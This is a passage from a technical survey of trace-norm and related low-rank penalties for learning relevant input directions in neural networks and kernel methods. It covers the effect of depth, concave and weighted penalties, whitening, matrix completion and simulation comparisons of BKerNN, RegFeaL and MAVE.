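The same preference can remove directions that matter. As long as no two training inputs coincide, some function of a single direction fits the data exactly. Almost any direction works, because two inputs have the same projection only when the direction is perpendicular to their difference. The function can then interpolate the labels linearly between the projected points. If two projections nearly coincide but their labels differ, the function is very steep between them and has a high R_2 value. But the R_L value of a one-direction function is its R_2 value raised to the power 2/L, so with enough linear layers even a very steep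 function has a low R_L value.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with 32 observations of f*(x) = σ(x_1) − σ(x_2), which has two relevant directions and an R_2 cost of 2. They estimate that the lowest R_2 cost of any one-direction fit is about 287.5. By the theorem, the cost of f* is at most 2 at every depth. The cost of the one-direction fit is 287.5^(2/L), which is 44 at L = 3, 3.5 at L = 9, and below 2 from L = 17. From that depth on, the global minimum no longer has the structure of the true function. This is consistent with their simulations, in which networks with L up to 9 never had too few directions. They recommend using validation data to choose L, as with λ.

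### Extra ReLU layers

Replacing the extra linear layers with ReLU layers changes what depth favours. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, set out the comparison. For a fully linear network the representation cost is Σ_i σ_i^(2/L), where the σ_i are now the singular values of the product of all L layers, and it tends to the rank of that product. For a ReLU network they report bounds due to Arthur Jacot, which apply to continuous piecewise linear functions. As L grows, the cost ends up between two other measures of rank:

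- the Jacobian rank, which is the largest rank that the matrix of partial derivatives takes (ignoring sets of inputs of measure zero);
- the bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of intermediate variables through which one can compute f as one piecewise linear function applied to another.

If f has a single output and is not constant, both equal 1, since f itself can serve as the only intermediate variable. The limiting cost is therefore 1 whether f depends on one direction or on all d. Deep ReLU networks might still tend to depend on few directions at moderate depth, but Parkinson and colleagues found no sign of this in small simulations.

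A function with several outputs can also have a bottleneck rank that differs from the number of input directions in which it varies. For example, the function with outputs |x_1| + |x_2| and 2(|x_1| + |x_2|) has bottleneck rank 1, because the first output determines the second. But it varies in two input directions, and with extra linear layers its cost tends to 2. Jacot conjectured that the cost of a deep ReLU network always tends to the bottleneck rank. Ongie and Parhi list this conjecture as open.

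### Balanced layers and the neural feature ansatz

The results on representation cost describe global minimisers, or functions whose cost is close to the minimum, but do not establish whether gradient descent finds them. The linear layers are balanced if W_l'W_l = W_(l+1)W_(l+1)' for each neighbouring pair. Balanced layers attain the minimum in the factorisation formula even when the network is not at a global minimum, because they have the same non-zero singular values and matching singular vectors.

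Tansley and colleagues use a lemma of Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, by which the difference between the two sides shrinks as e^(−2λt) under gradient descent with infinitely small steps and weight decay λ. The sum of squares of the linear layers therefore approaches the Schatten penalty on the current W, whatever solution training is heading toward. This can be slow. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0001, reducing the difference by a factor of 100 takes about 2.3 million steps. The lemma assumes a differentiable loss, so it does not formally cover the ReLU.

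Balance ties the very first matrix to the product. Substituting the balance condition repeatedly into WW' = W_1 ... W_p W_p' ... W_1' gives

WW' = (W_1W_1')^p, or W_1W_1' = (WW')^(1/p).

With two linear layers, W_1W_1' is (WW')^(1/2), the matrix whose trace is the trace norm of W.

This relation is a case of the neural feature ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured from experiments. It states that after training, the first layer's matrix W_1W_1' is proportional to some power of the gradient outer product averaged over the training inputs. In a fully linear network with p layers, that average is WW', where W is the product of all the layers. Tansley and colleagues conclude that the ansatz holds with exponent 1/p, throughout training if the layers start balanced and in the limit under weight decay if they do not. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had proposed the exponent 1/2 and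 proved it for two linear layers.

The ansatz can fail for nonlinear networks. In the first section's two-neuron network for max(0, x_1) + max(0, x_2), WW' is the identity. If the inputs are equally likely to fall in each quadrant, C_f is a quarter of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and no power of that matrix is proportional to the identity. Adding the idle third neuron from that example makes the ansatz hold exactly, with exponent 1. But weight decay shrinks an idle neuron's input weights to zero, so the ansatz would fail again after training.

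Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with an identity. At any stationary point of the empirical risk plus ½λ‖W‖_F², the gradient with respect to W is zero. Multiplying that equation by W' gives

WW' = −(1/(nλ)) Σ_i ∇ℓ_i x_i',

where ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on observation i with respect to the input x_i. Each term contains one gradient and one input, whereas each term of the gradient outer product matrix contains two gradients. For a class of kernel methods that learn a matrix W, Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that the two relations combine the same pairwise terms with different weights, which helps explain why the ansatz usually holds. They also construct data for which its prediction is almost uncorrelated with the trained weights, although the identity still holds.

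With a single output, ∇ℓ_i is a multiple of ∇f(x_i), so the identity implies that the columns of W lie in the span of the gradients of f at the training inputs. Those gradients are also combinations of the columns of W, so the columns and the gradients span the same subspace. At a stationary point with weight decay, the rank of W therefore equals the number of directions in which f varies at the training inputs. This is true of ordinary networks too, including one that computes f_2 in the three-point example. Weight decay alone is enough to give W this rank, and the extra linear layers are what give functions that vary in fewer directions a smaller penalty.

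## Where the trace norm fails and what is done about it

Most of the trace norm's failures come from its dependence on the size of the singular values, which rank ignores.

### Shrinkage of useful directions

Soft-thresholding subtracts the same amount τ from every singular value. To remove the directions that noise creates, τ has to be as large as the largest singular value of the noise, which also shrinks the singular values of the useful directions by τ.

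Suppose we observe a 20 by 100 matrix W* of rank two, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 added to every entry. The singular values of the noise lie roughly between √100 − √20 = 5.5 and √100 + √20 = 14.5, so τ must be about 14.5 to remove all the noise. If the two true singular values are much larger than this, keeping them in full gives a squared error of about 2 × (20 + 100 − 2) = 236. Subtracting 14.5 from each adds about 420, which nearly triples the error. Halving τ would cut the added error to a quarter, but would leave most of the 18 spurious directions in the estimate.

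Yang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Data-driven Smooth-to-hard Spectral Regularization for General Linear Inverse Problems*, call the shrinkage from soft-thresholding a persistent absolute bias, because the amount lost stays the same however large the true singular value is. In a network, larger output weights can make up for shrinkage by the same proportion in every direction, but soft-thresholding shrinks weaker directions proportionally more. With a threshold of τ = 1, singular values of 5 and 2 become 4 and 1, so the weaker direction falls from 40% of the stronger one to 25%.

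The simplest remedy is to refit. One keeps the left singular vectors that survive the penalty, projects the inputs onto them, and fits a new model to the projected inputs without the trace norm. The penalty in the first stage stays convex, and the second stage has only a few inputs. But the second stage can't recover a direction that the first stage removed, and it no longer shrinks a spurious direction that the first stage kept.

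### Concave penalties

Follain and Bach mention refitting but choose concave penalties, which grow more slowly for large singular values. For BKerNN they offer

(1/2s) Σ_i log(1 + sσ_i/√m), with s > 0.

At σ_i = 0, this penalty has the same slope as the feature penalty, 1/(2√m), so it discourages new directions just as strongly. As σ_i grows, the slope falls in proportion to 1/(1 + sσ_i/√m), so the penalty shrinks large singular values only slightly. As s tends to zero, the penalty approaches the trace norm.

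RegFeaL instead uses a power r, which Follain and Bach set to 0.33 in practice. Its alternating algorithm sets the new weight η_a proportional to the eigenvalue raised to the power (2 − r)/2. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, the algorithm then penalises the weaker direction 47 times as heavily as the stronger one, compared with ten times for r = 1.

Yang and colleagues start from the thresholding rule and work back to the penalty. Their rule replaces a singular value y with

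y / (1 + exp(−a(y/t − 1))),

where t sets the position of the cut-off and a its sharpness. Values well above t stay almost unchanged and values well below it almost vanish.

The table shows the effect of one step of each method on the singular values 5, 2 and 0.4. The first three penalties have weight τ = 1, and the logarithm is log(1 + x). The logistic rule uses t = 1 and a = 10.

| Penalty | Singular values after the step | Slope of the penalty at zero |
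|---|---|---|
| Trace norm | 4, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Logarithm | 4.83, 1.62, 0 | 1 |
| Square root (r = 1/2) | 4.77, 1.61, 0 | infinite |
| Logistic rule | 5.00, 2.00, 0.001 | 0 |

The slope at zero largely determines each penalty's other drawbacks. If the slope is infinite, zero is a local minimum no matter how strong the evidence for a direction. For y = 5, the objective ½(x − 5)² + √x is 12.5 at x = 0 and rises to 12.55 at x = 0.01, although its minimum is 2.21 at x = 4.77. A descent method that has removed a direction can therefore fail to restore it. The logarithm avoids this problem in the table's setting, because ½(x − y)² + (τ/s)log(1 + sx) is convex as long as sτ is at most 1. With a larger s, this objective can also have two local minima.

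The logistic rule never produces an exact zero, because near zero its penalty behaves like a very steep squared penalty. The analyst therefore still has to choose a cut-off to determine the rank.

A nonconvex penalty can still give a convex problem if the loss curves upwards enough to compensate. Yang and colleagues show that adding ½ρ‖X‖_F² to their penalty makes it convex exactly when ρ is at least 1 − 1/L, where L is the steepest slope of the thresholding rule. For a = 10, L is about 3.1 and the required ρ is about 0.68. The loss ½‖X − Y‖_F² has a curvature of 1, so denoising a matrix with this penalty is still a convex problem. As a grows, the rule approaches hard thresholding and the required ρ approaches 1. But this compensation only works when the loss curves upwards in every direction, and a network's loss does not, as the example of the two neurons aP and (2 − a)P showed.

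Theory for these penalties also lags behind practice. Follain and Bach prove risk bounds that do not cover them, and describe analyzing concave penalties for infinitely wide networks as an open problem.

### Reweighting

Bach first estimates W by ordinary least squares and then replaces ‖W‖_tr with ‖AWB‖_tr, where the fixed matrices A and B are large in directions where the least-squares estimate is small. The penalty is still convex because AWB is linear in W. The resulting estimate has the correct rank with probability tending to one, without the condition that the plain trace norm needs.

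In the earlier example that violated this condition, W* was diag(1, 1, 0), and the third diagonal entry entered the estimate because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 exceeded the limit of 1. With 10,000 observations and noise of standard deviation 1, the least-squares estimate of that entry is typically about 0.02. Weights inversely proportional to the least-squares singular values therefore raise the limit for the third direction from 1 to about 50, far above 1.2.

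This method requires an initial estimate. Computing one by least squares takes at least dm observations, which is 2,000 for a 20 by 100 matrix, and avoiding that requirement was a main reason to use the trace norm. First-layer weights have no such estimate, because the data do not determine W. One can instead compute new penalty weights from each successive fit, but this amounts to minimising a concave penalty, which again loses convexity.

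### Rescaled and duplicated neurons

Rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network can bring the trace norm of W as close to zero as we like without changing the function. If we penalize only W, the training problem therefore usually has no minimum, because we can always improve the objective by shrinking the input weights and enlarging the output weights to compensate.

Weight decay on the output weights stops this. Take the penalty ⅓‖η‖² + ⅔‖W‖_tr, which Parkinson and colleagues derive from one extra linear layer. If we multiply the input weights and biases by c > 0 and divide the output weights by c, it becomes

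⅓‖η‖²/c² + ⅔c‖W‖_tr,

which is smallest at c³ = ‖η‖²/‖W‖_tr, where it equals (‖η‖ ‖W‖_tr)^(2/3). This product does not depend on the scale. For the running example with neurons P and −P, both norms are √2, which gives the cost of 1.59 from the previous section. Shrinking the input weights by a factor of 100 would raise the penalty to about 6,667.

In BKerNN, the kernel term ½θ'Kθ plays the same role. For f(x) = |P'x| with projected inputs between −3 and 3, a single neuron of length β has a total penalty of 3/β + β/2. The penalty is 3.5 at β = 1 and 300 at β = 0.01, and it reaches its minimum of 2.45 at β = √6.

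Duplicating neurons causes a different problem. Replacing a neuron of output weight η with p copies, each with output weight η/p, leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the trace norm of the neuron's input weights by √p, as it did for the ten copies of P in an earlier section. A λ that suits a narrow network is then too large for a wide one that has learned the same function with repeated neurons.

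Weight decay on the output weights also solves this problem. If each of the p copies has input weights w/√p, a bias scaled in the same way, and output weight η/√p, the copies together still compute the original neuron's output, and both WW' and the sum of squared output weights are unchanged. A penalty on the sum of |η_j| would not have this effect, because the same change multiplies that sum by √p.

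BKerNN's division by √m corrects for copying every neuron equally often, but not for copying only some. For example, two neurons with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a feature penalty of 0.707. If we duplicate the first, BKerNN averages over three neurons instead of two, so to keep the kernel unchanged, the weight vectors must have length 3/4 for each copy and 3/2 for the other neuron. The feature penalty then rises slightly to 0.739, so it still depends on how the network represents a function. The basic penalty is 0.5 in both cases.

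### Units and correlated inputs

An invertible linear change of the input coordinates does not change the rank of the weights. If the new inputs are Tx, the weights (T')⁻¹W give the same function and have the same rank as W. Their singular values are guaranteed to be the same only if T is a rotation or reflection.

Putting the inputs on a common scale removes the effect of their units but not of their correlation. Suppose two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The variance is 1.9 along (1, 1)/√2, the direction of their sum, and 0.1 along (1, −1)/√2, the direction of their difference. For w'x to have standard deviation 1, w must have length 0.73 in the first direction or 3.16 in the second.

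This can make the penalty lower for a network that uses two directions than for a network that uses one. One neuron that computes the difference between x_1 and x_2 with standard deviation 1 has a trace norm of 3.16. Two neurons that compute x_1 and x_2 separately, each with standard deviation 1, have a trace norm of 2.

The remedy is whitening, which applies the trace norm to S^(1/2)W instead of W, where S is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The squares of the non-zero singular values of S^(1/2)W are the non-zero eigenvalues of W'SW, the covariance matrix of the neurons' inputs w_j'x. The values w_j'x do not depend on the coordinates chosen for x, so the new penalty doesn't either. In the example, the penalty falls to 1 for the single neuron and to 1.69 for the pair, so the one-direction network now has the lower penalty.

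Whitening requires an estimate of S, and that estimate is poor when d is large. With 1,000 inputs and 500 observations, the sample covariance matrix has rank below 500, so the whitened penalty places no penalty on weights in more than half of all directions. Whitening also treats a direction with very little variance the same as any other, even if that variance is mostly measurement error. The plain trace norm favours directions in which the inputs vary strongly, much as principal component analysis does. This is an advantage when the index space lies in those directions.

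### Uneven sampling

A related failure is easier to analyse in matrix completion. Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2010), in *Collaborative Filtering in a Non-Uniform World*, study matrices in which some entries are much more likely to be observed than others. Film ratings are an example, because a few users and films account for a large share of the data.

Their counterexample is an N by N matrix containing two blocks with no rows or columns in common. Block A has N^(2/3) rows and columns, and block B has N/2 of each. Half of the observations fall in each block, evenly spread within it. The true matrix has rank k, with entries of about 1 and equal singular values in each block.

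To fit B, we have to allow a trace norm of at least (N/2)√k, which is also enough to memorise a large sample in A. A matrix that reproduces q entries of size 1 in A and is zero elsewhere has rank at most N^(2/3), so its trace norm is at most √(qN^(2/3)). This is within the limit when q is at most (k/4)N^(4/3). With fewer observations in A than that, the method can fit the noise there perfectly and learn nothing about the other entries of A. For N = 1,000,000 and k = 2, the threshold is 50 million observations. Minimising under a rank constraint, if we could do it, would need only on the order of kN = 2 million, up to logarithmic factors.

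Penalizing the trace norm causes the same problem as limiting it. In one simulation, Salakhutdinov and Srebro used a true matrix of rank two with a 300 × 300 block A and a 4,700 × 4,700 block B. The trace norms of the true blocks are 300√2 ≈ 424 and 4,700√2 ≈ 6,647. The blocks have the same rank and each contributes half of the data, but B's penalty is almost 16 times as large, so a λ large enough to prevent overfitting in A is too large for B.

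They correct this with the weighted trace norm,

‖diag(√p) X diag(√q)‖_tr,

where p and q now hold the probabilities of observing each row and each column. In the simulation, each row and column of A has probability 1/600 and each of B has 1/9,400, so both blocks have a weighted trace norm of 0.71. With the best λ for each method, the weighting reduced the mean squared error from 0.498 to 0.430.

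The row weights are a special case of whitening. If we encode user i as a one-hot input vector x, then E[xx'] is diag(p). Replacing the covariance S with this matrix turns S^(1/2)W into diag(√p)W.

The weighted version also predicted better on the Netflix data, which contains about 100 million ratings from 480,189 users. With 30 factors, its root mean squared error on Netflix's qualification set was 0.9105, compared with 0.9235 for the plain trace norm. Raising the probabilities to the power 0.9 reduced the error slightly further, to 0.9091.

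The weighting penalises users with many ratings more heavily than users with few, which looks odd at first. Many competitors in the Netflix Prize had already been using it without knowing. They shrank a user's factors slightly each time one of that user's ratings came up in training, so the factors of users with more ratings shrank more often. Salakhutdinov and Srebro suspect that this practice began as a programming error.

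The remedy needs the probabilities p and q, which in practice come from counts. At first it also had no general guarantee. *Learning with the Weighted Trace-norm under Arbitrary Sampling Distributions* (2011) shows that the weights need a correction before the method works for every sampling distribution.

### When the trace is fixed

The trace norm of a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues is its trace. If the problem fixes the trace, the penalty is constant and so has no effect.

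All correlation matrices of a given size have the same trace norm, whatever their rank, because every diagonal entry is 1. For example, the 2 by 2 correlation matrix with off-diagonal entry ρ has eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, which sum to 2 for every ρ, although the rank drops to one at ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. Density matrices, which describe quantum states, have a trace of one by definition, so physicists who want a low-rank estimate have had to drop a constraint during the minimisation and restore it afterwards.

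The same thing can happen in a quadratic network. Suppose all output weights are 1 and we fix the scale by giving every neuron length one. The trace of M = WW' is then m whatever directions the neurons have, so penalising the trace norm of M does not favour any directions over others. The trace norm of W still depends on the directions, but it is not convex in M.

Miao, Pan and Sun (2012), in *A Rank-Corrected Procedure for Matrix Completion with Fixed Basis Coefficients*, subtract a linear term from the penalty:

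‖X‖_tr − tr(F'X).

The fixed matrix F is computed from an initial estimate of X. If the rank r is known, F can be the sum of u_i v_i' over the r leading pairs of singular vectors of that estimate. Subtracting a linear function preserves convexity.

In the 2 by 2 example with r = 1, if the initial estimate has a positive correlation, its leading eigenvector is u = (1, 1)/√2 and the penalty becomes 2 − u'Xu = 1 − ρ. This falls as ρ rises and reaches zero at the rank-one matrix with ρ = 1. If the initial estimate has the wrong sign, the penalty is 1 + ρ and pulls the solution towards the wrong rank-one matrix.

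The method therefore needs a reasonable initial estimate. When the rank is known, the correction improves Miao and colleagues' error bound if the initial error, measured in the Frobenius norm, is below 0.535 times the smallest non-zero singular value of the true matrix. With an ideal correction, the bound falls to between 36% and 59% of its original value. One correction is usually enough, but Miao and colleagues repeat it two or three times when there are few observations. Yin and Xin's penalty, introduced earlier, is the trace minus the Frobenius norm. It also works when the trace is fixed and needs no initial estimate, but it is not convex. For the 2 by 2 example it equals 2 − √(2 + 2ρ²), which is zero at ρ = 1 and ρ = −1.

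### Low rank and few inputs at once

Sometimes the relevant directions are few and also involve only a few inputs. Oymak, Jalali and colleagues (2012) prove in *Simultaneously Structured Models with Application to Sparse and Low-rank Matrices* that, for linear measurements, adding the group lasso to the trace norm to exploit both properties barely helps.

Let W* be a d by d matrix of rank k whose non-zero entries all lie in an s by s block. It has k(2s − k) free parameters, which is 36 for s = 10 and k = 2. The table shows how many Gaussian measurements different methods need for d = 1,000, leaving out constant factors.

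| Method | Order of measurements needed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Trace norm | kd | 2,000 |
| Group lasso on rows or columns | sd | 10,000 |
| Any weighted sum of these norms | at least the smaller of the two | 2,000 |
| Joint minimisation of rank and non-zero rows and columns | the larger of sk and s log(d/s) | 46 |

This is because, if W* minimises a penalty among all matrices that fit the data, some subgradient of the penalty at W* (the gradient, or a substitute where the penalty has a kink) is a linear combination of the measurement matrices. With n random measurements of a matrix with d² entries, every such combination is nearly at right angles to W*, with a cosine of at most about √(n/d²).

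Any subgradient of the trace norm at W* has inner product ‖W*‖_tr with W* and Frobenius norm at most √d. If the k singular values of W* are equal, the cosine of the angle between the subgradient and W* is therefore at least √(k/d). Recovery then requires √(n/d²) to be at least about √(k/d), so n must be at least of order kd. A subgradient of a weighted sum of norms is a weighted sum of their subgradients, so its cosine with W* cannot fall below the smallest of the bounds for the separate norms, whatever the weights.

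The theorem describes how the number of measurements required grows with d, but its constant is weak. The proof guarantees failure only below a hundredth of the number in the table. For d = 1,000 that threshold is 20 measurements, which is fewer than the 36 free parameters. For d = 1,000,000 it is 20,000, while the joint method's requirement grows only with log d.

There is a similar gap for a single quadratic neuron with s non-zero weights of equal size, where M = ww' has both low rank and few non-zero entries. Penalizing a combination of the trace norm and the sum of absolute entries requires on the order of min(s², d) Gaussian measurements to recover M. Solving the non-convex problem that imposes both constraints directly requires on the order of s log(d/s). For s = 30 and d = 1,000, these expressions equal 900 and about 105.

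The theorem does not provide a practical remedy. The joint problem is intractable in general, and Oymak and colleagues conclude that a better convex method would need a penalty that is not a function of the separate norms. Such penalties exist in principle, but minimising them is often intractable too. The theorem does not cover methods that work in stages, such as selecting inputs first and directions afterwards. It also does not apply directly to first-layer weights, because the data are not linear measurements of those weights.

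### The cost of singular value decompositions

In BKerNN, solving for the n coefficients usually takes longer than thresholding the singular values. Ordinary networks, however, train on small batches of observations. For d = m = 1,000 and batches of 100, computing the first layer's outputs takes 100 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10⁸ multiplications. A full singular value decomposition takes on the order of 10⁹ or more, so thresholding at every step would take up most of the training time.

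Writing W = UV' and applying weight decay to both factors avoids the decomposition. With 50 columns in each factor, the same batch needs 10⁷ multiplications. The Netflix experiments used this form because the full matrix would have had 8.5 billion entries, while the 30-column factors had 15 million. But to match the trace norm, each factor needs at least as many columns as the rank of the best W, and with 1,000 columns the batch would take twice as long as without factors. The squared penalties are also smooth, so after a finite number of gradient steps the unwanted singular values are generally small but not zero.

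*Q3R* (Ghosh, Nguyen and Kümmerle, 2025) keeps W as a single matrix and computes a decomposition only occasionally. It starts from a penalty that equals ½σ² for each singular value σ below a threshold ε and grows like ε² log σ above it. Above the threshold the slope is ε²/σ, so with ε = 1 the penalty shrinks a singular value of 5 with a strength of 0.2, compared with 1 for the trace norm. Every T steps, the method replaces this penalty with a quadratic function of W that has the same value and gradient at the current weights. Computing the quadratic's gradient between updates requires no new decomposition.

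At each update, ε falls to the (r + 1)-th singular value if that is lower, where r is the user's chosen target rank. The update therefore needs only the leading singular values and vectors. For r = 50 in the example above, this takes on the order of 5 × 10⁷ operations, about a twentieth of a full decomposition. Computing the gradient of the penalty takes about as many operations again at every step. Ghosh and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that the quadratic function never falls below the concave penalty, which would justify the replacement.

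They tested the method on transformers, to compress the networks and not to find relevant inputs. After training a small image classifier, they truncated its weight matrices to 20% of the original parameters. Their best version then classified 65.5% of test images correctly. A rival method, which replaces each matrix with a product of three and applies weight decay as in the previous section, reached 50.4%. A network trained without any low-rank penalty reached 12.1%. Before truncation, however, the best factorised network was more accurate than theirs, at 74.5% compared with 69.9%.

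Ghosh and colleagues report a consistent advantage over ordinary training on the larger ImageNet collection, but their figures include exceptions. When they truncated only the attention matrices, to 10% of their parameters, the ordinarily trained network scored 25.5% and theirs scored 17.1%. The method also has two settings to tune, λ and the target rank, and too large a λ drives the weights towards a useless matrix of very low rank. Since W stays a full matrix throughout training, the method saves memory only after the final truncation.

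## Experiments on simulated and real data

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the index space, so one can check whether a method finds it. The result applies only to data that follow a multiple-index model. With real data, nobody knows whether there is an index space or what it is, so one can only compare prediction errors.

Follain and Bach ran simulations with both of their estimators. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023), in *Linear Neural Network Layers Promote Learning Single- and Multiple-Index Models*, simulated networks with extra linear layers. Few of these simulations use exactly the trace norm. Follain and Bach ran RegFeaL with the power r = 0.33. Parkinson and colleagues used validation data to choose L between 3 and 9, and weight decay amounts to the trace norm only at L = 3.

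Most of the experiments measure prediction accuracy by R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error on test data to the variance of the test responses. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a method that always predicts the mean. Noise in the responses limits how high R² can go, and the table gives approximate limits derived from the formulas that generated the data.

| Simulation | Inputs | Relevant directions | Training observations | Highest possible R² | Penalty |
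|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKerNN, five penalties | 20 | 5 | 214 | 0.83 | Trace norm and four others |
| BKerNN and two rival methods | 3 to 50 | 3 | 10 to 500 | 1 | Trace norm |
| RegFeaL, sine function | 10 and 40 | 2 | varied | 0.8 | Power r = 0.33 |
| RegFeaL, polynomial | 10 and 40 | 2 | varied | 0.9 | Power r = 0.33 |
| Extra linear layers | 20 | 1, 2 or 5 | 64 to 2,048 | about 0.99 | Schatten, q from 1 to 1/4 |

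### Five penalties in BKerNN

Only one of these experiments changes the penalty and keeps everything else the same. Follain and Bach drew 20 inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and generated responses in three ways, each with noise of standard deviation 0.5:

- a sum of sin(x_a) over all 20 inputs, which they describe as having no underlying structure;
- the same sum over only five inputs;
- a sum of sin(p_a'x) over five random orthogonal directions p_a.

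They fitted BKerNN with 20 neurons to 214 observations, tested it on 1,024 more, and repeated this 20 times for each kind of data.

When the data had no underlying structure, all five penalties predicted about equally well. When five inputs mattered, the two group-lasso penalties did best, and when five directions mattered, the trace norm and its concave version did best. In both cases the concave version beat the convex one. The theory of the penalties suggests this pattern, but two features of the design make it weaker evidence than it seems.

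The experiments use the same formula for λ with every penalty, without tuning it. The formula is twice the length of the longest input vector divided by n, which is about 0.03 here. But the penalties are on different scales. Since log(1 + x) is never more than x, the concave version is never larger than the trace norm for the same weights. Its advantage may therefore come partly from a weaker penalty overall, and tuning λ separately for each penalty would show how much.

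The sine function is also almost linear over the range of these inputs. The projections p_a'x have a standard deviation of 0.58, and a linear function explains about 98% of the signal's variance in the third kind of data and 99.8% in the first two. Because a linear function varies in only one direction, the data with "no underlying structure" come very close to a single-index model with direction (1, ..., 1), and the five directions in the third kind of data almost reduce to their sum. On the third kind, ordinary linear regression on all 20 inputs would reach an R² of about 0.79, and the highest possible value is 0.83. The experiment therefore mostly tests how well each penalty helps find one direction.

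One simulation varied the number of neurons, using the basic penalty and 412 observations of 20 inputs. The response was less linear, 2π(|x_1| + ... + |x_5|) with little noise. This function has kinks along five different planes, so BKerNN needs at least five neurons to represent it. With too few neurons, BKerNN fitted even the training data poorly. Beyond a certain number, adding neurons made little difference, up to the maximum tested, 50. Users can therefore choose a large number of neurons and rely on the penalty to control the fit.

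### BKerNN against a ReLU network and kernel regression

In a second experiment, Follain and Bach compared BKerNN, using the plain trace norm, with two other methods. The first was a ReLU network with 50 neurons, the same number as BKerNN. The second was kernel ridge regression with the fixed kernel (‖x‖ + ‖z‖ − ‖x − z‖)/2, which extends the Brownian kernel to several dimensions but cannot learn directions. They generated ten data sets for each combination of sample size and dimension, with the noiseless response |sin(p_1'x) + sin(p_2'x) + sin(p_3'x)|.

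To measure how well a method finds the index space, they take the k leading left singular vectors of W and compute

1 − ‖Π − Π̂‖_F²/(2k),

where Π and Π̂ are the orthogonal projections onto the true and estimated subspaces. (When k is more than half of d, they divide by 2(d − k) instead.) For k up to d/2, this score is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. A randomly chosen subspace scores k/d on average, which is 0.2 for d = 15 and k = 3.

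With 15 inputs, all three methods predicted better as the sample grew. BKerNN needed the fewest observations to predict well, the ReLU network needed somewhat more, and kernel regression improved much more slowly. BKerNN also recovered the index space, which the ReLU network did not do at any sample size up to 500.

With 212 observations and up to 50 inputs, every method got worse as the dimension rose, kernel regression fastest and BKerNN slowest. The subspace scores of BKerNN and the ReLU network both fell, BKerNN's only slightly less. Some of this decline comes from the score itself, because the average for a random subspace drops from 0.3 with 10 inputs to 0.06 with 50.

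BKerNN's success with 15 inputs is more impressive than it looks, because the response varies much more along one of the three directions than along the other two. Its mean squared slope is about 2.2 along p_1 + p_2 + p_3, but only about 0.04 along each of the others. A method that found the first direction exactly and guessed the other two would score about 0.43, so BKerNN had to find the weak directions as well to score close to 1. The lack of noise must have helped, since even moderate noise would hide slopes that small.

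The ReLU network's failure is harder to interpret. It was trained for 1,500 steps with a fixed learning rate, and its listed settings include no weight decay. Without it, nothing removes what is left of the random starting weights in W. If the score is based on the weights, it can be low even when the fitted function varies mainly in the right directions. A score based on gradients would avoid this problem.

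BKerNN differs from the ReLU network in both its penalty and its learned nonlinearities, so the better predictions could come from either. Running BKerNN with the basic penalty on the same data would separate the two effects.

Another simulation, mentioned earlier, used Gaussian or exponential kernels instead of the Brownian kernel. It had 45 inputs and 214 training observations, and the response was 2π times the absolute value of the sum of five projections, plus noise. Because the sum of five projections is also a projection, this is a single-index model, and its signal is a multiple of the running example |P'x|.

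All three kernels fitted the training data very well, but the Gaussian and exponential kernels had much larger test errors than the Brownian kernel, even though cross-validation chose λ for each. Follain and Bach attribute this to local minima. A good training fit does not rule that out, because the solution's penalty could still be unnecessarily large. Comparing the final objective across several random starts would test this more directly. The response also suits the Brownian kernel, which can represent it exactly with one neuron, whereas a Gaussian kernel produces smooth functions and can only approximate the kink. This simulation used the basic penalty, so it is not evidence about the trace norm.

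### RegFeaL against local averaging

Follain and Bach compared RegFeaL with MAVE, an established method for multiple-index models that uses local averaging and no penalty. They also included kernel ridge regression with the same Hermite polynomials as RegFeaL, but without any learning of directions. Two directions mattered, out of 10 or 40 inputs with variance one. Writing z_1 and z_2 for the two relevant projections, the responses were

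- sin(2z_1) + sin(2z_2), with noise of standard deviation 0.5;
- z_1 + z_2 − z_1² − z_2² + 2z_1z_2³ − 4, with noise of standard deviation 2.5.

After RegFeaL or MAVE had estimated the directions and their number, the inputs were projected onto these directions and a new spline regression was fitted to the projections. The R² values for the two methods therefore measure the quality of the chosen directions and do not depend on how well RegFeaL's own polynomials fit the response.

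For the sine response with 10 inputs, RegFeaL and MAVE performed about equally well. With enough observations, both recovered the index space perfectly and reached the highest possible R². With 40 inputs, MAVE performed poorly when there were few observations, and RegFeaL needed a much larger sample to learn the index space accurately. When the two relevant directions were individual inputs, the variable-selection version of RegFeaL did well with either 10 or 40 inputs and did not need many observations. MAVE needed more because it cannot use the fact that the relevant directions are individual inputs.

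Follain and Bach suggest that polynomials fit a sine function poorly, and the Hermite expansion supports this. If z is Gaussian, about 46% of the variance of sin(2z) comes from terms of degree five or higher, which RegFeaL penalises most heavily. With 40 inputs, there are 1,086,008 Hermite terms of degree five. Only two of them matter if the coordinates already line up with the relevant directions, but the signal can be spread over a huge number of them before the rotation is known. The rotation is difficult to find because RegFeaL samples only some of the terms. In the variable-selection version, the coordinates line up from the start, which may be why it needed fewer observations.

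On the degree-four polynomial response, RegFeaL found the index space about as well as MAVE for both input dimensions. With 40 inputs it also predicted better, because MAVE consistently chose too few directions. When the estimated directions are inaccurate, a few extra ones can recover some of the lost signal. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding, described in an earlier section, that setting k too high is safer than setting it too low. Kernel regression did poorly with 40 inputs for both responses.

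Two smaller experiments tested the algorithm on the noiseless sine response. The first used 5,000 observations and 10 inputs, and each direction started with a 0.1 share of the penalty. Over ten iterations, two shares rose above 0.1 and most of the others fell, so counting the shares above 0.1 would have given the correct number of directions. RegFeaL needed fewer iterations to find the directions than to fit the function well. In the second experiment, sampling more Hermite terms improved the predictions and the estimated directions up to a point, after which it only added computation.

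The convex version of RegFeaL, with r = 1, could perform quite differently in all of these experiments.

### Extra linear layers

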